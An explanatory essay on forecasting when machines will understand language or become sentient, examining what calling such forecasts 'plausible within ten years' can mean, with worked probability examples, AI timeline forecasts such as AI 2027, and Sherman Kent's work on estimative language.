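# Forecasting When Machines Will Understand Language or Become Sentient, and What It Means to Call This Plausible

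## Language understanding, sentience and forecasts of when machines will have them

Forecasts of machine understanding and sentience are predictions that computers will, by some date, grasp what words mean or have experiences that feel good or bad. In 1950, Alan Turing published an early forecast of machines that could converse. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* lists later predictions, most of them about AI that matches humans in general ability. Many people who make such predictions give no probability and typically say something like "It is plausible that machines will understand language within ten years."

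A plausibility claim is a statement that an event is plausible, possible or realistic by some date, without a numerical probability. It has a hedge ("it is plausible that"), an event ("machines will understand language") and a horizon ("within ten years"). It also depends on unstated conditions, such as research continuing much as before. Two people can agree with the claim and still disagree about what the hedge and event mean, how long the horizon is, and which conditions apply.

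Calling a forecast "plausible" conveys only roughly how strongly the speaker believes it, since some readers take the word to mean fairly likely and others take it to mean not ruled out. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of that forecasting group's own dates, gives an example of the problem this causes. Between 2013 and 2017, one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered it a "plausible possibility" that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) would arrive in his lifetime. His colleagues could find no figures from those years, so their record of his dates starts in 2018, when he gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040.

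The time horizon seems to be the clearest part of the prediction. Ten years from December 2026 is December 2036, and the prediction is correct if the event happens at any time in between. But "machines" might mean one system in one laboratory or the products that most people use, and the first can come years before the second.

Careful forecasters state the conditions their forecasts depend on. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the AI researchers they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, wrote that such a disruption might be an end to the long improvement in computer chips, the collapse of society, or a decision to stop because of safety concerns. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able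 to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they call for a slowdown. If the industry took their advice, the forecast would no longer apply, so a later arrival would not show that it was wrong.

Omitting a forecast's condition can also mislead readers. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance if research continues undisturbed and a 10% chance otherwise, and thinks research is 75% likely to continue undisturbed. The forecaster's overall probability is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%. Someone who hears "60%" without the condition will think the event is more likely than the forecaster does.

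The event being forecast is the hardest part to define. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, warns that a forecast may be most precise about the date and least precise about what is being measured.

### What counts as understanding language

"Understanding language" can mean performance that anyone can observe, such as answering questions, translating or keeping up a conversation, or it can mean a grasp of meaning, which an observer has to infer. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a remark that a colleague is "always on time". If the speaker offers no other praise, they probably think little of the colleague. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what text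 comes next. They can often draw this kind of inference, but the textbook reports that the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a program that does so understands the remark.

The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument for distinguishing fluent language use from understanding in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a manual of rules for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. Someone could correctly forecast that the room would answer in good Chinese, but on Searle's view would be wrong to forecast that it would understand Chinese, even though observers would have the same answers as evidence for judging both forecasts.

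One reply to this argument, set out by van Duijn and colleagues, is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice or a prime number directly, and text is full of the relations that give such words their meaning. Another reply is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, so a model that learns from that community's writing might be able to refer to it too. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick would rather settle the question by examining the models' internals than by thought experiment.

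A grasp of meaning also comes in degrees. "More people have been to Russia than I have" reads smoothly until one asks what it compares. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence to distinguish shallow from deep understanding. Casto and colleagues argue that the brain's language network provides only shallow understanding, since it responds about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog. Deep understanding requires passing the information on to other regions, which build models of the people, objects and places that the words describe. This hypothesis about brains still needs testing, but it matters for forecasts because the paper names GPT-2, a language model from 2019, among the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. The event in the sample sentence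 therefore happened years ago if shallow understanding is enough, but may still lie ahead if deep understanding is required.

Performance can overstate or understate ability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it in ways that no person who could give the definition would. They also point out that a child may fail a psychological test because the wording of a question confused her, and that a model may fail because of the format in which it has to answer. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no definition of "understanding" is generally accepted. A forecaster who uses the word without defining it therefore leaves readers to choose a definition.

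### What counts as sentience

In the narrow sense, sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Subjective experience is broader and also includes experiences such as seeing red or thinking hard about a problem. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) uses "sentience" and "consciousness" roughly interchangeably to mean subjective experience. A being has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that being, which most people think is true of a bat but not of a water bottle. Chalmers warns that other writers use "sentient" to mean self-aware, as intelligent as a human, or merely responsive, as in an article that attributed sentience to neurons in a dish. A prediction of "sentient machines by 2035" could use any of these meanings.

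Great skill does not require sentience, as far as anyone can tell. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) contrasts AlphaFold with language models, whose fluent speech encourages people to see a mind in them. A forecast that computers would predict protein structures has come true, but that does not show whether computers have experiences.

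Sentience without much skill seems equally possible. Chalmers notes broad agreement among researchers that many animals are conscious, including cats, mice and perhaps fish, though none of these can hold a conversation. Consciousness is in some respects a lower bar than human-level intelligence, and it evolved first. A machine might therefore become sentient before it can talk well, or it might never become sentient, however well it talks.

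Researchers disagree about how separate intelligence and consciousness are. Fleming was responding to a *Nature* article in which, by his account, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi separate the two and define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". He objects that this definition settles the matter in advance, because anything a scientist can measure in a machine is a function and so counts as intelligence, and no experiment could ever provide evidence of consciousness. He adds that research on human consciousness has advanced by linking it to particular functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking. If Fleming is right, some kinds of performance are evidence about experience. Forecasts of when machines will achieve those kinds of performance would then be relevant to sentience, though they would not be forecasts of sentience itself.

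Chalmers's forecast treats the capabilities of future systems separately from their consciousness. He thought it reasonable to give a probability above 50% that within a decade there would be extended language models with senses, bodies, models of the world and of themselves, unified goals and a few further features, and with behaviour comparable to that of animals we take to be conscious. He also thought it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that such systems would be conscious if they came about. Multiplying the two gives 25% or more, though he warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously. Engineers could check most of the first prediction when the decade is up, but nobody at present knows how to check whether such systems are conscious.

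### The terms forecasters use

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Chalmers's figure is a credence of at least 0.25. A credence of 0.25 is how confident one should be that the top card of a well-shuffled deck is a spade.

A *probability distribution over dates* spreads belief across the times at which an event might happen. *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that in 2021 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky gave "transformative" AI, roughly AI that can automate scientific and technological work, a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers later dates and the possibility that such AI never arrives. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening, in this case 2060. The *modal date* is the single most likely year,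 which can be quite different from the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, and 2029 and 2030 10% each, with the rest spread thinly over later years, the modal date is 2027 but the median falls in 2030. The AI Futures Project complained in early 2026 that several newspapers had compared its old modal date with newer median dates as if they were the same quantity.

*Operationalisation* replaces a vague event with an observable one. Muehlhauser defined a machine that can do most human jobs as one that, for 95% of the occupations on an official American list, performs at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of these numbers can change the forecast date. Muehlhauser noted that someone worried about unemployment would care about machines that cost about as much as human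 workers, while someone worried about losing control of AI might look at a handful of occupations and ignore cost.

*Resolution* means deciding afterwards whether the event happened, using criteria that people need to have agreed on in advance. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of whether Presidents Putin and Zelensky will meet before 2026. Somebody has to define what counts as a meeting, including whether a video call would qualify. Resolution is a different job from forecasting, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) likens it to checking a fact.

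With these terms, one can rewrite the sample sentence as "If no government halts AI research, there is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2036 a machine will answer questions about 100 unpublished short stories at least as well as the median adult reader." A panel could resolve this forecast in an afternoon or two. But it is about performance rather than understanding, so a follower of Searle could accept it and still reject the original. A similar forecast for sentience is hard even to write because, as Chalmers notes, consciousness has no standard operational definition.

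*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives statements an 80% probability, about 80% of them turn out true, so measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass a given score by next year, may not carry over to distant and vague ones. Calibration cannot be measured for claims that something is plausible, because they give no number to compare with the outcome.

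### Where things stand in late 2026

If we judge by performance, machines already understand language. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that talk "just like we do", write and run code, search the web and carry out tasks in the world. Progress is still speeding up. Lifland and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that the developer Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On 1 December, Fleming wrote of "staggering advances in mathematics" within a few weeks.

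Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate among linguists, holds that it is now hard to maintain that the leading models "do not understand language at all", even if they do it differently from people. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in 2025 that language models have "neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes this passage and disagrees with it. Van Duijn and colleagues take an intermediate view, that models learn from text a structure that mirrors parts of the world, but how well they use it depends on how familiar the wording is. GPT-4, released in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. Later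 reasoning models do much better, but they are still less accurate when the sentence is improbable.

Opinion on sentience is at least as divided. Fleming has heard some able scientists and philosophers say that AI is obviously not conscious and others say that it probably already is, and he doubts both claims. Seth, Block and Tononi want researchers to assume by default that AI is not conscious. Models' own reports do little to settle the question. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that several small models do not report being sentient, and found no sign that they were being untruthful. Other models have claimed rich inner lives. Van Duijn and colleagues discount such reports because the training text is full of human descriptions of experience, and a model can play a character that claims to be conscious as easily as one that denies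 it.

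## What "plausible within ten years" can mean

"Plausible" can mean "not ruled out" or "fairly likely", but it can also mean that an event is a serious contender among the alternatives, or likely enough to be worth preparing for. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that his fellow futurists often used "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and asked them to keep the three apart. Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to assess it.

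### Not ruled out by what we know

In its weakest sense, "plausible" means that, for all the speaker knows, the event may happen. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, and it depends on the speaker's knowledge as well as on the world. Before testing a 40-digit number, a mathematician can truthfully say that it may be prime. Once she finds a factor, she can no longer say so, although the number has not changed. Possibility in principle is different, since a philosopher may hold that a machine could in principle understand language and still have no opinion about the next ten years.

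The weak sense of "plausible" is useful early in an inquiry, before anyone has estimated a probability, and in answering a claim that something is impossible. If a critic argues that no program could ever understand a sentence, finding a gap in that argument is enough to make machine understanding plausible in this sense, without any forecast.

This test is too weak, because hardly anything fails it. Most people would say we cannot rule out that sentient machines will exist by 2036, or that they won't. People who know less will also find more things plausible, because they know fewer strong reasons to rule them out. Some people use an even weaker test, and call an idea plausible when they have noticed no contradiction in it but have not looked very hard. For them, "plausible" expresses less confidence than "possible", which suggests that somebody has checked for contradictions.

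The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, separates several kinds of possibility that the weak sense does not distinguish. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible, since the idea involves no contradiction, but it would break the laws of nature. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan would break no law of nature, but nobody could build one. A technology is feasible if people could build it and it fits existing constraints such as money, infrastructure and law. A feasible technology may still not be plausible. Cities could run horse-drawn buses again, but nobody expects them to. Nordmann calls a feasible development plausible only if we can easily imagine it happening and would not be greatly surprised if it did.

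Disagreements about machine sentience often start much lower on this ladder. Someone who thinks experience requires a living body denies that a sentient computer is physically possible. An engineer might accept that it is possible and doubt only that anyone will build one by 2036. Both would reject "sentient machines are plausible within ten years", but a breakthrough in engineering would change only the engineer's mind.

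### A serious contender among rival hypotheses

A stronger sense of "plausible" compares an event with its rivals. The plausible hypotheses are the ones still in the running to become the probable one. Imagine an urn with 100 balls, numbered from 1 to 100, from which someone draws one at random. Ball 23 has only a 1% chance, but no other ball has a better one, so it seems fair to call drawing it plausible. Now imagine an urn with 33 cyan balls, 33 magenta, 33 yellow and one black. The black ball also has a 1% chance, but each of the other colours has 33%, and many people would not call drawing black plausible. (Some would, and would add "but unlikely". They are using the word in its weak sense.)

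The two cases differ only in how the speaker groups the outcomes. If the coloured balls are also numbered, and the black one is number 23, then "ball 23" and "the black ball" are the same ball. A speaker who groups the balls by number will call drawing it plausible and one who groups them by colour will not, even though they agree about every probability.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster spreads a 50% chance of machine sentience evenly over the next fifty years, at 1% a year, and leaves the other 50% for "later or never". If she compares single years, 2034 is as likely as any other year in that period. If she compares decades, the next ten years have a 10% chance, the same as each of the four decades after them. But if she asks only whether sentience will arrive within ten years, she compares a 10% chance that it will with a 90% chance that it won't.

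The contender sense works best for choosing what to investigate. If a field has a dozen theories of consciousness and nobody gives any of them more than 15%, a theory at 12% deserves a research programme. But a forecast that something will happen by a date usually has only one alternative, that it won't happen. The event is then a serious contender only if its probability is fairly high, and the forecaster might as well give the probability.

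### A probability above some threshold

Climate researchers at the University of Hamburg have tried to define "plausible" in terms of probability. *Key Findings*, from the first Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook by the research centre CLICCS, calls a climate future plausible if the centre expects it to unfold "with appreciable probability", given the physical and social evidence. A future needs only to fit what we know about climate and society to be possible. *Possible and Plausible Climate Futures*, a post on a University of Hamburg blog, gives examples. Europe could cover a large share of its energy demand with solar power from North Africa, but the post considers this possible rather than plausible because the technical uncertainties, investment risk and political instability are too great. It considers it plausible that cities will be better adapted to heat.

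An advantage of the threshold sense is that it makes "not plausible" a substantial claim. CLICCS's *Key Findings* (2024) calls reaching net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 "not plausible" because the researchers did not expect the necessary social changes to happen, not because it would break a law of nature.

The definition gives no figure for "appreciable", and CLICCS has a reason for not calculating one. Its *The plausibility of a 1.5°C limit to global warming* (2023) argues that nobody can assign probabilities to some social futures, a situation it calls deep uncertainty. CLICCS instead sets out a model of how the change would come about and then checks whether the evidence shows society moving that way. This is a sensible method, but it leaves "appreciable probability" as a judgement about a number that nobody has estimated. Another group could agree about all the evidence and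 still set a different threshold.

Even with an agreed threshold, you can't tell whether an outcome is plausible just by checking whether each step or route to it is plausible. Suppose "plausible" means a chance of at least 25%. If machine sentience requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 40% chance, each breakthrough is plausible but the chance of both is only 16%. If there are instead six mutually exclusive routes to machine sentience, each with a 10% chance, no single route is plausible but sentience has a 60% chance.

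"Plausibility squared" in Nordmann's title refers to a version of the first problem, judging what would be plausible in a future world that is itself only more or less plausible. In his example, police in a world where someone can read minds might plausibly arrest people before they commit crimes. A similar claim about AI is that a complete simulation of a human brain would plausibly feel pain. One can find this very convincing and still doubt that anybody will build the simulation by 2036. A forecaster can multiply numerical probabilities, as Chalmers did for conscious language models, but there is no rule for multiplying "plausible" by "plausible". Nordmann advises either stating openly how the assumed world differs from ours or keeping to claims about trends already under way.

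### Likely enough to justify preparing

Someone may call an event plausible to mean that it is likely enough to act on, even if they don't expect it, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. In the simplest case, if preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, preparing is worthwhile on average when the event's probability p is high enough that p × L > C, or p > C/L. For example, precautions that cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion are worth taking at any probability above 0.1%.

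Writing on AI welfare uses this kind of threshold, though it argues more from duty than from cost. In 2023 the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with a "non-negligible chance" of being conscious. They counted a one-in-a-thousand chance as enough, and argued that some AI systems will have at least that chance by 2030. The following year *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Long, Sebo and several co-authors, argued that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. It asks AI companies to acknowledge the issue, begin assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. A company could accept all of this and still think that its systems are probably not conscious.

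One in a thousand is a minimum, and someone who uses it may think the chance is far higher. But a reader who is told only that conscious AI by 2030 is a "non-negligible" or "realistic" prospect cannot tell whether the speaker means 0.1% or 40%. The case for taking precautions may be equally good at both figures, but they are very different forecasts.

Judging plausibility by what is worth preparing for also makes it depend on the stakes. Two people may agree that machine sentience by 2036 has a 2% chance. If one thinks it would be a moral catastrophe and the other thinks it would matter little, only the first will call it plausible. Nordmann gives an example against letting the stakes count this way. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might conceivably create a black hole that destroys the Earth. He thinks this proposition remains "simply implausible"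 despite the stakes.

The black hole may fail the test anyway, because its probability is too low to justify acting even given those stakes. But showing this requires an estimate of the probability, and the word "plausible" doesn't provide one. It seems clearer to say "this has about a 2% chance, and it would be bad enough that we should prepare", because people who disagree can then say which part they reject.

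### Plausibility in scenario planning

Scenario planners write several contrasting stories about the future so that an organisation can test its plans against each of them. The oil company Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning probabilities seemed to require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can make over a long horizon because some outcomes have not yet been imagined. Many later planners have asked for plausible scenarios instead of probable ones, though some methods, such as cross-impact analysis, do require probabilities. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) rejects the idea that planners have to choose between plausibility and probability, and suggests ways to combine them.

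Shell's objection has some merit for forecasts about minds. A forecaster in 1990 who tried to list all the ways a machine might come to hold a conversation could easily have left out training a very large network to predict the next word. But a forecaster can give a probability for "a machine will hold a conversation by 2030" without listing the ways, because there are only two outcomes, that a machine will or that it will not. The forecaster can allow for ways that nobody has thought of by raising the probability a little.

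Planners hoped that "plausible" would get people to consider more extreme futures than "probable" does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) by having 264 people give high and low values for future Covid deaths and house prices. Asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values slightly widened the range for house prices but made no detectable difference for Covid deaths. Asking for "surprising" values widened both ranges.

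Derbyshire and colleagues suspect that people judge plausibility, like probability, by comparing a story with what has happened before. If so, judgments of plausibility are a poor guide to anything without precedent. Machine sentience has no agreed precedent, so a person asked whether it is plausible may be reporting how closely the idea resembles machines or films they know.

Planners also use "plausible" for purposes other than forecasting. Urueña López distinguishes using it to limit which scenarios to consider from using it to help people anticipate futures they would otherwise ignore. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) calls a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". A planner can write a scenario in which machines understand language by 2036 to get a school board to think about teaching in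 that world. If machines still don't understand language in 2036, the planner will not have made a mistake, but a journalist who repeated the scenario as a prediction will have been wrong.

In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed uses of "plausible" and concluded that the word mixes how likely an event is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. They recommend stating both, with a range of probabilities where a single figure would be too precise. The chance of drawing a ball numbered 10 or lower from the urn of 100 is 10%, and nothing we could learn about urns would change it much. Somebody might also give machine sentience by 2036 a 10% chance, but a single convincing theory of consciousness could move that figure to 1% or 80%.

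### Formal plausibility measures

Mathematicians have a theory of plausibility that does without numbers. It starts, as probability theory does, with the set of all the ways the world might turn out, which it calls worlds. An event is a set of worlds, so "machines become sentient by 2036" is the set of all worlds in which they do. A probability measure gives each event a number from 0 to 1. Friedman and Halpern (2013), in *Plausibility Measures*, replace the numbers with values from any partially ordered set, meaning that some values rank above others but some pairs may have no ranking. The impossible event gets the lowest value and the certain event the highest. There is one further rule:

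If every world in A is also in B, then Pl(A) ≤ Pl(B).

An event is at least as plausible as any more specific version of it. If machines become sentient within five years, they also do so within ten, so anyone who finds the five-year claim plausible must find the ten-year claim at least as plausible, whatever they mean by the word. Because the order is only partial, a person may decline to say whether sentient machines by 2036 are more or less plausible than a crewed landing on Mars by then, whereas someone who assigns probabilities to both has to rank them or call them equal.

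Friedman and Halpern then add structure to see which parts of probability theory still hold. When two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Possibility measures, another special case, take the larger value instead of adding. In the urn with 33 cyan balls and one black one, each ball is fully possible, so each gets the value 1. "Black" therefore gets 1, and so does "not black", because the largest value among the 33 cyan balls is 1. This is the weak sense of "plausible" in mathematical form, and it has the same weakness, since an event and its opposite can both get the maximum value.

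A third special case ranks events by how surprising they would be, with 0 for no surprise at all. An event is as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. This resembles Nordmann's test of whether we would be greatly surprised, and it shows a risk in relying on that test. If all forty routes to machine understanding are very surprising, machine understanding also ranks as very surprising, and adding more such routes would not change that. Probabilities, by contrast, add up, so forty mutually exclusive routes with a 1% chance each give a total of 40%.

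The contender sense does not fit the theory. A plausibility measure assigns one value to each set of worlds, and "ball 23" and "the black ball" are the same set if the black ball is number 23. Anyone who calls one plausible and the other implausible must therefore specify how the outcomes are grouped, as well as a measure.

Partial orders are most helpful when experts disagree. *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* shows how to turn a set of probability measures into a single plausibility ordering. Suppose three experts put the chance of machine sentience by 2036 at 10%, 20% and 50%, and the chance of some other event at 10%, 40% and 50%, in the same order. Both sets of answers range from 10% to 50%, so the ranges alone don't distinguish the two events. But no expert thinks sentience is more likely than the other event, and one thinks it is less likely, so it is reasonable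 to rank sentience lower. All these theories concern comparisons between events. "It is plausible that machines will understand language within ten years" makes no comparison, so the mathematics is of little use until the speaker adds a second event or a number.

### What the ten years add

Let F(t) be the probability that the event will happen within t years. F(t) never falls as t grows. A claim that something is plausible within ten years concerns only F(10), and two people who agree on that value can still disagree widely about how likely the event is within five years or fifty.

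Suppose first that the event has the same chance h of happening in each year that it has not happened yet. The probability that it still has not happened after t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times, so

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t.

If F(10) is 10%, then (1 − h)^10 = 0.9, and h is about 1.05% a year. The median date is when F(t) reaches 50%, which means (1 − h)^t = 0.5. Solving for t gives 10 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 66 years. A person who says in December 2026 that there is a 10% chance within ten years, and expects the yearly rate to stay the same, has a median date around 2092. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

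| Chance within 10 years | Chance in the first year | Chance within 5 years | Time to the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 690 years |
| 10% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 66 years |
| 25% | 2.8% | 13.4% | 24 years |
| 50% | 6.7% | 29.3% | 10 years |

A constant rate may be a bad assumption for a technology that people are working hard on. If the yearly chance starts at the same 1.05% but doubles at the start of each new decade, the median comes after about 29 years instead of 66. There is also no median date if F(t) never reaches 50%. Suppose a follower of Searle thinks there is a 30% chance that a computer program can understand language at all. Her F(t) can never rise above 30%, but she could still put F(10) at 20% and agree that machine understanding is plausible within ten years.

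The average, or mean, date fails even more easily. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that any chance that AGI never arrives makes the expected arrival time infinite or undefined. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives, after 20 years on average, and a 10% chance that it never does. The mean would be 0.9 × 20 plus 0.1 times infinity, which is infinite. This matters for forecasts of sentience because many people think machines may never become sentient.

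The conditional mean, which averages arrival times over only the cases in which the event happens, can badly mislead. If a forecaster gives sentience a 5% chance of arriving within the next four years, with all times equally likely, and a 95% chance of never arriving, the conditional mean is two years, even though the forecaster thinks sentience will almost certainly never arrive. The post suggests that most people who mention a timeline probably mean the median, which the large forecasting sites also use. One reader replied that he usually thinks of the modal date, and that this tends to make timelines sound shorter.

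How much shorter depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant yearly chance of 1.05%, the most likely year is always the next one, because the event can happen in a later year only if it has not happened already. The same forecast therefore has a mode within the next twelve months, a median 66 years away and a mean about 95 years away.

### Modes and medians in the AI 2027 forecasts

The newspapers that confused modal and median dates were reporting on *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The year in its title was roughly the authors' modal date. When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several papers reported that it had delayed its prediction. The group says the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* confused the two kinds of date. Only the *Washington Post* also used the new median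 of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author.

Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the old modal date of 2027 instead would add another year. His co-author Eli Lifland moved from 2031 to January 2035. By default, the model's website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions. The four papers treated these as Kokotajlo's opinion, so some of the apparent delay was the difference between the two men's forecasts.

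For the new forecast, most of the papers used the date the model produces when every input is set to its own median. This date is not strictly a median, because it can differ from the median of the results. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other. Setting each stage to its median of two years gives a total of four years, but only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within that time, and the median total is ten years.

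The group's forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Anyone who puts that chance above 50% now has an earlier median than Kokotajlo did when *AI 2027* came out.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that no single date could have summarised such a forecast. His example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks most people who hear a year treat it as the point at which they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

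Ord also divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. As with the coloured balls, which outcome is most likely depends on how they are grouped. The next term is the most likely one, even though the most likely single year falls in the current term.

The first three terms add up to a 76% chance by January 2037, almost exactly ten years from now. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to take over the world and to double the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, so he puts the ten-year chance of that somewhat below 50%. Either man could truthfully have said that very powerful AI was "plausible within ten years", though Kokotajlo would have been greatly understating his view.

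### What a usable claim states

A plausibility claim is useful if it comes with a probability, a date, a description of the event precise enough to check, and any conditions. If the event may never happen, the claim should also include the chance of that. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives most of this in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He thought that what the AI developer Anthropic calls "powerful AI" was "plausible in 5 years" and more likely than not within ten, and he put the chance of it by early 2027 at about 6%. These figures are out of date after a year of fast progress, but the way he states them is still a good example to follow.

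Greenblatt first had to work out what was being predicted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities: doing virtually all the work of AI research without human help, doing virtually all of a given company's remote research work in most scientific fields, and doing the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, and proposed to count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July.

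The post gives no figure for "plausible in 5 years", but its other figures imply a range. The probability must be at least 6%, the figure for early 2027, because five years is a longer period. It must also be below 50%. Greenblatt wrote that he would move his median forward to the start of 2031 if progress in the first half of 2026 was much faster than he expected, so his median at the time must have been later than that. A footnote narrows the range further by giving 25% as an example of what "only plausible" means. Without these figures, a reader could have taken the phrase to mean anything from 0.1% to 60%.

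Giving probabilities for several dates also shows how Greenblatt expected the yearly chance of powerful AI to change. Suppose the 6% covers about eighteen months. At a constant rate, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.94^(10/1.5), or about 34%. Greenblatt put it above 50%, so he must have expected the yearly chance to rise. He thought 6% made powerful AI by early 2027 "very unlikely" and also found it "very concerning". Because he gave the number, readers could see that these descriptions were consistent.

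Anthropic's own forecast was less clear because its wording varied. In a March 2025 post about its recommendations to the American government, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote only that such AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei had written in an earlier essay that it "could come as early as 2026", but warned that it might take much longer. Greenblatt could not tell whether the company meant more than 50% or something nearer 25%, and settled on about 50% for the sake of argument. He noted that even a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions will often be wrong, so one miss should not count heavily against Anthropic. The recommendations also included the unqualified statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which he read as perhaps an 80% chance before January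 2029. If powerful AI has not been built by then, that miss should count for more.

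## Experiments on how people read words such as "plausible"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after it came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

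Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates what odds they had in mind when they all approved the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, so they disagreed about whether an attack was likely. A follow-up estimate that May, *NIE 29/1* (1951), repeated the phrase anyway. No invasion came, but this didn't show whose estimate was right, since even the member who said 80% had allowed a 20% chance of no invasion.

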